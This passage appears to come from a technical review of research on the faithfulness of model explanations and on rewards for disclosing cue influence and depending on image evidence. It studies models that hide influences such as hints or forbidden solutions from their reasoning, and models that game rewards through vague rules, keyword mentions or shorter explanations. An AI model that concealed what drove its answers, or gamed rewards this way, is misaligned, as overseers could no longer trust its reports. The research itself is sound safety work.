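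The difference between the measures matters most when a developer uses them as rewards. A mention reward rewards the model for mentioning factors that influenced its answer, while an agreement reward also rewards it for leaving out factors that didn't.

| Detector's habit | Mention reward | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 80% | 88% |
| Always mentions the caption | 100% | 20% |
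| Never mentions the caption | 0% | 80% |

A mention reward therefore favours a detector that lists everything in the photograph. An agreement reward removes that incentive, but a detector that never mentions the caption still scores 80%, because most captions had no effect. If the developer balances the data so that half the captions change the verdict, always mentioning the caption and never mentioning it both score 50%, and the detector has to distinguish the captions that changed its verdict from those that didn't to score higher.

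Balance affects the correlation too. Siegel and colleagues give the relationship

φ = √k · (TPR − FPR) / √((k · TPR + FPR) · (k · (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR))

where k is the number of influential additions divided by the number without influence, TPR is the share of influential additions that explanations mention (0.8 here), and FPR is the share of the others that they mention (0.1). With these rates, the correlation is 0.70 if half the additions are influential and 0.31 if only 2% are. Scores from different tests are therefore hard to compare, especially since random words rarely change an answer.

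### Studies that count only mentions

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with hints planted in the questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it influenced them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates do not measure how often a model credits a hint that did not affect its answer. They also depend on the judging method, since a second method lowered the rate for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9% and raised the rate for GPT-OSS-120B from 84.9% to 94.7%.

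Models mention some cues far more often than others. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) reports that vision-language models seldom mention implicit cues such as the order of the answer options. A detector that mentions the influence of a caption may therefore still omit the influence of the file format.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, found that a model can mention cues more often while also making more mistakes. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons in 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without a hint. When marks on the image pointed to a wrong colour, the model chose that colour in 44 scenes and mentioned no cue in 40 of them. When the researchers added a text hint for the same wrong colour, the model chose it in 49 scenes and mentioned no cue in only 6 of them.

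Most of the new disclosures were incomplete. Of the explanations for the 49 wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the text hint and only 8 mentioned the marks. A reward for mentioning any cue would go to all 35. The pattern appeared in three of the four models tested on polygons. This pattern does not show that disclosure causes errors, because adding the text also made the misleading suggestion stronger and easier to mention.

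Asking for disclosure did not reliably improve the answers either. In 40 of the scenes, a prompt that asked the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues reduced undisclosed errors from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the wrong colour in 39. Even so, this kind of disclosure is useful to a fact-checker, who can discount a verdict if she learns it came from the caption.

### Rewarding mention if and only if there was influence

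Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used agreement as a training reward:

r = 1 if mention and influence agree, and 0 otherwise

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on two kinds of addition. One was a random word, such as an adverb before a verb, which a language model had screened for sounding natural. The other was an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". Each training run used only one kind, with up to 6,000 examples from e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and Social IQA, which asks about everyday social situations.

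An addition to a question that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's, so Cheah and colleagues built a separate, balanced dataset for each model. During training, the model received the question with the addition and the answer it had chosen, then generated 16 explanations. GRPO updated the model using only the explanations, so training rewarded the model for reporting an influence but not for resisting it.

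The table shows the correlation between influence and mention before and after training. The new question sets were ComVE, which tests common sense, and StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Opinions, same question sets | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.058 → 0.607 |
| Opinions | Opinions, new question sets | 0.012 → 0.246 | 0.048 → 0.691 |
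| Random words | Random words, same question sets | 0.048 → 0.536 | 0.210 → 0.404 |
| Random words | Random words, new question sets | −0.073 → 0.070 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Opinions | Random words, same question sets | 0.048 → 0.178 | 0.210 → 0.208 |
| Random words | Opinions, same question sets | 0.038 → 0.057 | 0.058 → 0.069 |

The reward worked on the kind of addition it targeted. What the models learned about opinions carried over to new questions very well for Qwen and partly for Llama, but what they learned about random words hardly carried over. Training on one kind of addition barely helped with the other, apart from a small gain when Llama trained on opinions and was tested on random words. Cheah and colleagues write that this gain went from random words to opinions, and take it as a hint that Llama learned an abstract rule, but their table of results does not support that direction.

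Opinions may have been easier because a model can do well on them with the simple rule of mentioning the opinion whenever its answer agrees with it. The opinions always favoured a wrong answer, so a model that gave that answer had probably been swayed. A model could follow this rule without any insight into how it reached its answer. No such rule exists for random words, which may be why that training did not transfer.

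Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways a model could game the reward. It could copy large parts of the question to make mentioning an influence more likely, but copying did not increase noticeably in the cases where models correctly mentioned one. It could also write less to reduce the risk of mentioning something by accident, and the trained models did write shorter explanations, especially when they did not mention the addition. Shorter explanations may improve precision, but they give readers less to check.

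Another weakness of the reward is that a program detects mentions by searching for the inserted word. In one example, a character named Remy is in a hurry to give directions. Inserting "tutorially" into one option moved the model's answer from that option to one about making sure the directions were accurate. A trained model then explained that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were accurate "or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contains the word, but it contains no indication that the word changed the answer, and it contradicts the answer the model gave.

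Some of the measured gain may also come from outdated labels. Cheah and colleagues recorded which additions influenced the models' answers before training, and did not measure how much those answers changed afterwards. They suggest recomputing influence at every step, which would take more computation but base the reward on the current model.

They also trained models more directly, to answer only yes or no when asked whether the addition had changed their answer. Qwen learned this fairly well for random words, with a correlation of 0.55 between its predictions and the actual changes. But when asked to explain their answers, models trained this way still gave generic reasons or wrote that the word had not affected the decision. So a developer who wants explanations to disclose such influences has to train on the explanations themselves.

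### Whether an explanation helps to predict the model

The Remy example satisfies a test for mentions but would not help anyone predict what the model does without the word. Counterfactual simulatability measures this directly. An observer, either a person or another model, sees a question and the model's answer and predicts its answer to an altered question. The explanation's value is the improvement it brings:

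gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

For the forgery detector, the altered input could be the same photograph with a clean bookshelf. An explanation that mentions only the lip would lead the observer to predict "fake" again, which would be wrong if the verdict had depended on the bookshelf.

How much an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers depends on the observer as well as the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) altered yes/no questions from StrategyQA in several ways, such as replacing "all" with "some". Explanations written after the answer raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 0.32 and that of a stronger judge, which could already guess many of the answers, by 0.16. Chain-of-thought gave similar gains, and human participants also predicted better with explanations. These gains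 show that the explanations were useful, but an explanation can help by revealing what the model believes about the topic, even if it omits what influenced the answer.

### Training on an observer's predictions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that makes these predictions accurate. Their main experiments used planted cues, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers:

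1. The model answers the question with the cue and without it.
2. An observer model reads the question with the cue, the chain-of-thought and the answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the observer to the right prediction.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

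They score the result with the G-mean, √(TPR × (1 − FPR)), where TPR is now the share of influenced answers that the observer detects and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. An observer that always reports an influence, or never does, scores 0 regardless of what share of the answers were influenced.

For gpt-oss-120b, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one of them, SNLI, the observer detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with fewer than 3% false alarms. An observer that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain did not come from the influence becoming easier to detect in the answers themselves. Training also beat the best prompt that Hase and Potts tried, by 25 points for Qwen3-235B and 35 for gpt-oss-120b. It usually lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 points.

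This criterion is stricter than requiring a mention of the influence, as one example shows. A user asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat her husband's last donut, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning, then argued that the offence was minor and answered "no". After training, it argued that the answer would normally be "yes", stated that it would adjust to the user's perspective, and answered "no". Only the later reasoning shows what the model would have answered without the user's opinion.

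Rewriting worked better than pure reinforcement learning with the same criterion. It reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, whereas reinforcement learning took more than ten hours. On types of cue that were not in the training data, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, while rewriting barely changed its length.

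The gains were much smaller for cues against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

The gains also did not extend far beyond planted cues. In a separate experiment, a language model altered the questions in more varied ways, such as asking about a different substance or changing "most" to "least". Training on these alterations improved the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, the improvement came from more predictable answers, not better reasoning. On the other two, the reasoning's contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between planted cues and these broader alterations. A developer could use their method to make a forgery detector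 disclose the influence of captions, but should not expect it to start disclosing the influence of background textures.

### Explanations that mislead strong observers

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on real user conversations, and an investigator model looked for odd responses and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

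They then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to write explanations like the investigator's, with each cause backed by an edit that would test it. Five observer models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits in new cases. The untrained models' explanations did not help the observers. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone. The trained models had learned to describe specific edits confidently, but their descriptions were often wrong.

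Karvonen and colleagues also tested the same models with planted user opinions. They included only responses that agreed with the opinion, so a model could not succeed by checking for agreement, unlike in the tests by Cheah and colleagues. The table shows how often each model attributed its answer to the user's opinion.

| Model | Opinion had influence | Opinion had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1% | 1% |
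| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% |

Training raised the smaller model's rate of mentioning the opinion from 1% to 84%, but the model had learned to cite it almost every time, whether or not it influenced the answer. The correlation between influence and mention was only about 0.03. It was about 0.30 for the larger model, which had learned to mention the opinion somewhat more often when it influenced the answer.

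Training the models to give yes-or-no predictions of the effects of edits worked more consistently. Both models improved on new conversations and on planted hints, and came close to Opus 4.8 on the conversations. As in the experiments by Cheah and colleagues, predicting an influence was easier to teach than explaining it. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on data about Qwen3-8B's behaviour, and it predicted that behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did after the same training. The result was the same with the two models swapped. The models therefore seem to have learned general patterns in how a given model behaves, rather than gained special access to their own workings.

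These results do not directly contradict those of Hase and Potts, because Karvonen and colleagues trained models to imitate written explanations and did not reward them for an observer's success. But they do show a risk in any reward based on an observer, which is that a confident explanation can earn a reward from a weak observer that a stronger one would not give. A developer can guard against this by using a strong observer and rewarding only the improvement that the explanation makes to its prediction.

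### Changing the explanation or changing the behaviour

When a model's explanation does not match its behaviour, training can change either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Self-CTRL*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for a general rule about which requests it refuses, separately recorded its responses to such requests, and rewarded agreement between the rule and the responses. In one version, training changed only the rule, and in another it changed only the responses.

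To test the rules, another model used them to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of these before training and 92% after training on the rules. In a simpler experiment, models learned to imitate flips of biased coins and then to state each coin's bias. On coins left out of this training, the R² between the stated bias and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

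Models tended to earn the reward for agreement with vague rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any response and so predict nothing. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific conditions and used several judges with different ethical outlooks, who would probably disagree about a vague rule. The data also had to include both requests the model refuses and requests it answers, because Qwen3-8B refused so rarely that a vague rule could score as well as a precise one. Similarly, if a forgery detector were trained only on photographs it calls fake, the rule "I look for signs of editing" would fit all of them.

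Changing the responses instead made the model safer, reducing the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15.0% to 0.5%, but it did not make the rules better predictors of behaviour. For the forgery detector, training could similarly change the explanation so that it names the bookshelf, or change the verdict so that it depends on the mouth. Either change would earn a reward for agreement between the two, so the developer has to decide whether training may change the explanation or the verdict.

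### Explanations tailored to a reward model

Rewards can also teach a model to hide an influence. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied this in *Truthful or Fabricated?* They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct maths problems along with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. Reward models, which score responses according to learned human preferences, gave high scores to correct answers but lower ones to responses that admitted using the book, so a correct answer with no admission scored highest.

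Even before training, having the solution raised accuracy by 18.1 points, while the rate at which the model admitted using it differed by only 1.6 points. When the researchers sampled 16 responses and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Part of the rise in accuracy came from selecting better responses in general, since the advantage from having the solution shrank slightly. The effect was clearer in a second task, where the model had to choose "his" or "her" in sentences that mentioned an occupation, without relying on stereotypes. Selecting by reward raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. The gap between this share and the share for the same sentences with a neutral word in place of the occupation grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points.

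Their remedy was to show the reward model the result of an intervention. They removed the solution or the occupation and ran the model again. If the answer changed, then before scoring the original response they added a sentence to it saying that the model had used the forbidden information. A stricter version added the sentence only if the original answer was the correct or stereotypical one and the new answer was not.

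They then used the scores to select pairs of better and worse responses for training. The table gives the share of hidden influences, meaning cases where the forbidden information produced the correct or stereotypical answer and the explanation did not mention this. These results are for the larger of two reward models.

| Training | Maths | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
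| Admission added after any change | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Admission added under the stricter rule | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The intervention nearly halved hidden influences on the pronoun task but made little difference on the maths task. It reduced them in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary training, across both tasks, both reward models and two ways of sampling answers.

A fall in hidden influences does not necessarily mean that the explanations became more honest. Ferreira and colleagues added the admission whether or not the response already contained one, so the reward model could penalise any use of the book, disclosed or not. This directly encourages the model to stop using the book, but only indirectly encourages it to disclose that use. Either change would help readers of the explanation.

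The method also requires the developer to already suspect a particular influence and to make a convincing version of the input without it. Convincingly removing a bookshelf from a photograph is harder than removing a solution from a text prompt.

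## Rewards that pay for depending on image evidence

A developer can train a model to use image evidence by rewarding it for finding better evidence, or by altering the evidence during training and rewarding the model for responding to the change. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*. They measured how much two existing models used their image crops, trained a new model to use its crops more, and repeated the measurements.

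### Wrong crops and wrong text

The two models were DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, whose rewards include bonuses for zooming in. In one test, Liu and colleagues replaced each crop with one from the wrong place, moving and resizing the model's box until its overlap (IoU) with the original was below 0.1. In the other, they had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the model's written reasoning, such as a wrong colour taken from the answer options. Each test changed only the crops or only the reasoning. The table shows the accuracy changes in percentage points.

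| Model | Benchmark | Wrong crops | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −0.75 | −13.25 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | +0.12 | −9.00 |
| Pixel Reasoner | V* | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| Pixel Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −0.14 | −4.51 |
| Pixel Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −0.55 | −3.16 |

All the text effects were statistically significant and none of the crop effects were. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore their crops.

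The comparison exaggerates the difference because an inserted mistake suggests a particular wrong answer, while a crop of the wrong place only leaves out the right answer, and the model still has the full image. Keeping the text fixed also preserves descriptions of the real crops, but Wang and colleagues found similarly small changes for these two models on V* when they replaced crops during live runs.

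Many of the original crops were also of little use. Liu and colleagues scored them in two ways, with GPT-4o as the judge:

- Relevance: the crops support the model's answer.
- Sufficiency: the judge can answer the question correctly from the crops alone.

On V*, DeepEyes scored 50.0% for relevance and 59.4% for sufficiency, and Pixel Reasoner scored 26.2% and 41.0%. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *CodeV* that, among correct answers on V*, at least one crop contained an object from the question in 57% of cases for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel Reasoner. Some of the models' lack of dependence on crops may therefore be harmless, because a model should ignore a crop that shows the wrong thing.

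### A reward for small, sufficient crops

Liu and colleagues trained a model of the same size as Pixel Reasoner with this reward:

R = R_answer + R_format + 0.5 · r_s · r_m

r_s is 1 if a judge answers the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. r_m rewards small crops. It is the average crop size among the rollouts for the same question, divided by the crop size of this rollout, with a maximum of 2.

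Suppose four rollouts of the forgery detector have crops of 100, 200, 300 and 600 units (invented numbers). The average is 300, so r_m is 2 (capped from 3), 1.5, 1 and 0.5. If every crop is sufficient, the bonuses are 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. If the smallest crop cuts off the lip and the judge can no longer answer, its bonus is zero. The detector therefore gains by cropping tightly, as long as the crop still contains the evidence the judge needs.

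Without r_m, nothing discourages large crops, and a crop of the whole image always includes the evidence. A model trained with r_s alone made two crops per question, each covering almost the entire image.

The bonus rewards finding the evidence separately from answering correctly, so a rollout with a small, sufficient crop and a wrong answer can still earn up to 1.0 from it. That would equal the reward for a correct answer if a correct answer is worth 1.

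The method needs no hand-drawn boxes, but it needs a capable judge throughout training. Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is about ten times the size of the model they were training. Training ran for 80 steps, each with 128 questions and 8 rollouts per question, so the judge had 81,920 rollouts to check.

### Four rewards from the same starting point

Liu and colleagues also trained models with other rewards, starting from the same fine-tuned model. One reward included the fading bonus for visual operations that Su and colleagues designed for Pixel Reasoner. The table shows the results on V*. Crop area is the total area cropped for each question, as a share of the image.

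| Reward | Relevance | Sufficiency | Crop area | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 20.0% | 28.8% | 15% | 1.43 |
| With the bonus for visual operations | 3.7% | 7.9% | 8% | 0.99 |
| With r_s alone | 25.7% | 58.1% | 199% | 2.00 |
| With r_s and r_m | 61.3% | 75.9% | 4% | 1.00 |

Rewarding the model for visual operations reduced sufficiency to 7.9%, well below the result without the bonus. The model still zoomed in on nearly every question, but the crops rarely showed anything useful. This directly supports the concern about rewards that count references without checking their content. However, the released version of Pixel Reasoner, which its developers trained with the same kind of bonus, reached 41.0%, so the bonus does not always cause such a drop.

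On V*, whole-image crops were sufficient less often than tight ones, probably because the targets are too small for the judge to recognise without enlargement. On HR-Bench 4K, the order was reversed, with sufficiency at 58.6% for r_s alone and 51.4% for the full reward. On that benchmark, a model that learned to crop the whole image would satisfy the judge more often.

The researchers did not replace the crops of the models trained with the other rewards, so the comparison shows which reward produced the best crops but not which one made a model use its crops most.

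### Retesting the trained model

The full reward clearly improved the crops. Sufficiency on V* was 75.9%, compared with 41.0% for Pixel Reasoner. When people judged the same crops, the scores were 71.7% and 43.7%, so the gain did not come from using GPT-4o as the judge. The result also held when Liu and colleagues trained on Pixel Reasoner's data instead of DeepEyes's. Accuracy on V* was 91.1%, compared with 85.9% for Pixel Reasoner.

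The evidence that the model used its better crops is much weaker. Wrong crops lowered its accuracy on V* by 3.66 points, compared with 1.64 for Pixel Reasoner. This was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the published effects and p-values imply that it rests on very few answers:

| Model | Questions with a crop | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 191 | 4 | 2 |
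| Pixel Reasoner | 183 | 4 | 1 |
| Trained with r_s and r_m | 191 | 7 | 0 |

Wrong crops changed whether the answer was correct in 7 cases for the new model, 6 for DeepEyes and 5 for Pixel Reasoner. Most of the difference in accuracy comes from whether those answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

On HR-Bench, the average effects were −0.63 points on the 4K images (p = 0.61) and −1.66 on the 8K images (p = 0.11), neither of which was significant. The effects were slightly larger for questions about a single object, at −2.27 and −1.93 points, both with p just below 0.05. Liu and colleagues also replaced the crops on V* with random noise, which lowered accuracy by 3.14 points (p = 0.07), and masked part of each crop, which lowered it by 2.62 points (p = 0.13).

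The new model also became more sensitive to wrong text. Inserting mistakes into the text lowered its accuracy on V* by 17.8 points, compared with 8.2 for Pixel Reasoner. The crop effect was about a fifth of the text effect in both models, so the training did not make the model rely more on visual evidence relative to text.

As in the earlier crop tests, a small effect does not prove that the model ignored its crops. But there is little reason to expect a large effect, because the model gets the reward when a separate judge can answer from its crop. The model can answer from the full image, draw a tight box around the relevant object and get the full bonus without using the crop. A reward for using the crop would have to compare the model's answers given the real crop with its answers given a different one, as Visual Evidence Gain does.

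Hou and colleagues used a similar reward for a model that writes short programs to crop and transform images:

R = λ_acc · R_answer + λ_tool · R_tool

The λs are weights, and R_tool is the average score that a judge gives to the results of the model's image operations. The judge receives the question and each result, but not the model's reasoning or code. A crop counts as useful if it clearly shows at least one relevant object, which is a looser standard than sufficiency. Hou and colleagues report that the training substantially increased what they call faithful tool use, meaning that the crops contain an object from the question. Like the reward, this measure checks where the model looks, not whether its answer depends on what it finds.

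### Comparing two kinds of hidden region

*Evidence-RL* (2026) builds an intervention into the reward. For each sampled response y, the training program hides a region Ω that probably contains the evidence, and measures how much less likely the response becomes:

s(Ω) = log π(y | I, q) − log π(y | I without Ω, q)

Here π is the model's probability, I the image and q the question. The program repeats this for three control regions of the same size elsewhere in the image, then calculates an evidence margin:

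m = tanh((s_evidence − μ) / (σ + ε))

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the three control drops, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The function tanh keeps the margin between −1 and 1. The reward is

R = R_answer · g(m) + 0.10 · m, with g(m) = ½ · (1 + tanh(m / 0.20))

g(m) is close to 1 for a clearly positive margin, close to 0 for a clearly negative one, and 0.5 when the margin is zero. A correct answer therefore earns little if the control regions mattered more than the evidence region.

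To see how this works, take a forgery detector that gives "fake" a probability of 0.94 because of the bookshelf, while the developer has marked the mouth as the evidence. These invented numbers give one margin by hand:

1. Hiding the mouth lowers the probability to 0.93, a drop of ln(0.94/0.93) = 0.011.
2. One control region covers the bookshelf and lowers the probability to 0.12, a drop of 2.058. The others leave it at 0.94 and 0.93, with drops of 0 and 0.011.
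3. The control drops have a mean of 0.690 and a standard deviation of 0.968.
4. The margin is tanh((0.011 − 0.690) / 0.968) = tanh(−0.70) = −0.61.
5. g(m) is 0.002, so a correct verdict with R_answer = 1 earns 0.002 − 0.061, or about −0.06.

The table compares this with two other cases, taking ε as negligible.

| Detector | Mouth hidden | Control regions hidden | Margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
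| Uses the mouth | 0.55 | 0.93, 0.90, 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Uses the bookshelf, which a control covers | 0.93 | 0.12, 0.94, 0.93 | −0.61 | −0.06 |
| Uses the bookshelf, which no control covers | 0.93 | 0.94, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.61 | 1.06 |

The reward can distinguish a detector that uses the mouth from one that uses the bookshelf, which no score of the output alone could do. But in the last row, where no control region covers the bookshelf, the detector that uses the bookshelf earns almost the full reward, even though hiding the mouth changed the probability by only 0.01. This happens because the formula divides a tiny difference by an even smaller spread. A developer could prevent this by requiring a minimum drop for the evidence region, using more than three controls, and placing some of them on prominent objects.

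All the rollouts in a GRPO group come from the same model, so two rollouts with the same verdict can receive different margins only if the calculation also includes the text each wrote before its verdict. The formula does not show this text, but the published examples suggest that the calculation includes it. In one example, two rollouts both gave "4" as the number of wheels on a vehicle. The one that assumed the usual two at the front and two at the back had a g(m) of 0.18, while the one that described the unusual arrangement in the image had a g(m) of 1.00.

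A developer also has to decide whether to keep that text when hiding the region. If the text stays, a verdict that follows from "the lip is blurred" may barely change, even though the model based that sentence on the image.

### What the evidence margin achieved

The *Evidence-RL* experiments used object boxes from COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs, as the evidence regions, instead of having people mark the evidence for each question. To hide a region, the program replaced the model's internal representation of it with the average of its surroundings, which should disturb the model less than a black patch.

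Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose for all four models in the study, by between 1.3 and 11.3 points. Qwen3.5-9B gained the most, going from 62.5% to 73.8%. A copy trained on the same data with a reward for correct answers alone scored 61.2%. This comparison may overstate the effect of the evidence margin, because something seems to have gone wrong in the copy's training. Its score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, fell from 66.2% to 36.0%, which accounts for a large part of the gap between the two averages.

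Higher accuracy does not show that answers depend on the evidence region. Results on the FREAK benchmark are more relevant because its images contradict expectations, such as glasses with only one arm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on FREAK rose from 12.2% to 26.4%, which suggests that the model relied less on what such objects usually look like. But SophiaVL-R1, which other researchers trained with a reward for reasoning quality and without hiding any image regions, reached 24.2% on FREAK.

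Some examples also show a drawback of this training. When a question asked for the mass of a cement truck and the image was blank, the original model chose the correct answer, 20 tons, from general knowledge, while the trained model wrote that it could not determine the answer from the image.

The margin is a noisy signal. Before training, hiding the evidence region had more effect than hiding the controls in 63.4% of counting questions, where chance would give 50%. For yes/no questions about whether an object was present, the figure was 55.0%. In 79% of the groups for those questions, every rollout received the same reward, which gave GRPO no learning signal. The forgery detector could have the same problem because it also has only two possible verdicts.

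The evidence region and three controls require four extra forward passes per rollout, or 128 per question with 32 rollouts. In these passes, the model only scores existing text. The finished model requires no extra computation to use.

### Using masks to guide attention

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) also hides evidence during training, but rewards attention instead of the size of the change. An earlier stage trains the model to direct its attention to marked regions before it reasons. In the reinforcement learning stage, the program masks those regions and measures how much the model's prediction changes at each token of its response:

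D_t = KL(p_t ‖ p̃_t)

p_t and p̃_t are the model's predictions for token t with the original and masked images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Tokens with a large D_t count as dependent on the evidence. The program then compares the average attention to the image at those tokens with the average at the others:

g = a_dependent / (a_other + ε)

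A correct answer earns an extra reward if g is greater than 2. Training calculates separate GRPO advantages for correct answers and attention and adds the attention advantage with a weight of 0.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

A model can earn this reward without becoming more dependent on the evidence. Suppose that attention to the image averages 0.30 at the dependent tokens and 0.20 at the others, which gives a ratio of 1.5 and no bonus. If the model lowers its attention at the other tokens to 0.14, the ratio rises to about 2.1 and the model earns the bonus, even if masking the evidence affects its answer as much as before. The masking test determines which tokens are compared, but a larger masking effect does not increase the reward.

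With the attention reward, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 51.3%, compared with 49.2% for the same earlier stage without that reward and 47.9% for ordinary GRPO alone. On DynaMath, which presents ten visual versions of each mathematics problem, the attention reward raised the share of problems with all ten answers correct from 24.2% to 26.8%. Since the correct answer can change with the image, this is some evidence of better use of visual information. But in a smaller model, raising the reward's weight from 0.1 to 1 made performance across the versions less consistent than with no attention reward.

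Gemini 3 Flash also checked whether responses correctly stated important visual facts and then used them in the argument. The trained model used 66.7% of the facts it stated correctly, compared with 63.3% for the original model, but it correctly stated only 61.3% of the important facts, down from 65.2%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of important facts that were both stated and used, which was about 41% for both models. The training seems to have removed unused facts more than it increased the use of facts. This could make the explanations easier to read, but a judge that reads the text cannot establish what the answer depended on.

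The method adds one forward pass per rollout and requires marked evidence regions for the training questions. Gemini 3 Flash produced these regions for 19,200 examples.

### Training on images with the evidence removed

Another option is to add altered images to the training data. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *DeFacto*, use three versions of each image:

- The original, where the model should answer the question.
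- A version with the evidence masked, where it should answer "Unknown".
- A version with irrelevant regions masked, where it should still answer the question.

The third version is there to stop the model from answering "Unknown" whenever it detects a mask. For the first and third versions, the answer reward is

R_answer = correct − γ_unk · unknown

For the version without the evidence, it is

R_answer = ρ_unk · unknown − γ_guess · (1 − unknown) − γ_corr · correct

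"Correct" is 1 if the answer matches the original correct answer, and "unknown" is 1 if the model answers "Unknown". The other symbols are positive weights. Because γ_corr is larger than γ_guess, a correct answer without the evidence gets a lower reward than a wrong one. Such an answer suggests that the model used something other than the evidence. Separate rewards score the format and whether the model's boxes overlap the evidence.

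Xu, Jing and colleagues automatically built a training set of about 100,000 images by having one model list the things each question refers to and a detector locate them. They report substantial gains in accuracy and in the agreement between evidence and answers, which they tested partly on 1,500 examples with human-checked evidence regions. The reward needs no extra passes to compare altered images, but using all three versions of a question takes about three times as many rollouts as using only the original.

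The forgery detector could satisfy most of this training by answering "Unknown" when the mouth is masked and otherwise judging by the bookshelf. It would have to locate the mouth but not examine the lip. This strategy fails only if the masks over irrelevant regions sometimes cover the bookshelf, so a developer should make sure those masks cover likely shortcuts.

The penalties also assume that the marked region contains all the evidence. If a forger altered both the mouth and an ear, the detector is still justified in answering "fake" when only the mouth is masked. Penalizing that answer would teach the detector to ignore the evidence on the ear.

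### A bonus for finishing the reasoning

A dependence reward can fail even when the intervention looks sensible, and the clearest example comes from text. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak at a given point in a group conversation or stay silent. The model reasons before it decides, and one version of the reward was

r = correct · (1 + 0.3 · dep)

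where dep is 1 if completing the reasoning changes the decision, compared with cutting the reasoning off partway.

Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of the original model's decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without proper reasoning, the model chose to speak almost every time, so disrupting the usual format caused much of the effect. Mendi and Bent therefore measured the effect of the reasoning's content by subtracting the first rate from the second, which gives 12.6 percentage points.

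| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| With the bonus for dependence | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

None of the trained models exceeded the original 12.6 points. Results were more consistent with the bonus, but runs with the same reward still differed by more than the two rewards' averages did. With a single run per reward, Mendi and Bent could have reported a large gain or a loss, depending on which runs they compared. They conclude that the bonus produced no measurable improvement, and suggest that a model can earn it by depending on the presence of finished reasoning, whatever that reasoning says.

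The bonus also has the same loophole as rewards for the causal importance of written reasoning. A forgery detector would receive a reward of 1.3 if it first argued for the wrong verdict and then reversed itself, but only 1.0 if it reasoned correctly throughout.

Each training run took two to three hours, and the bonus required only one extra decision per rollout, so repeating such experiments with several random seeds is practical.

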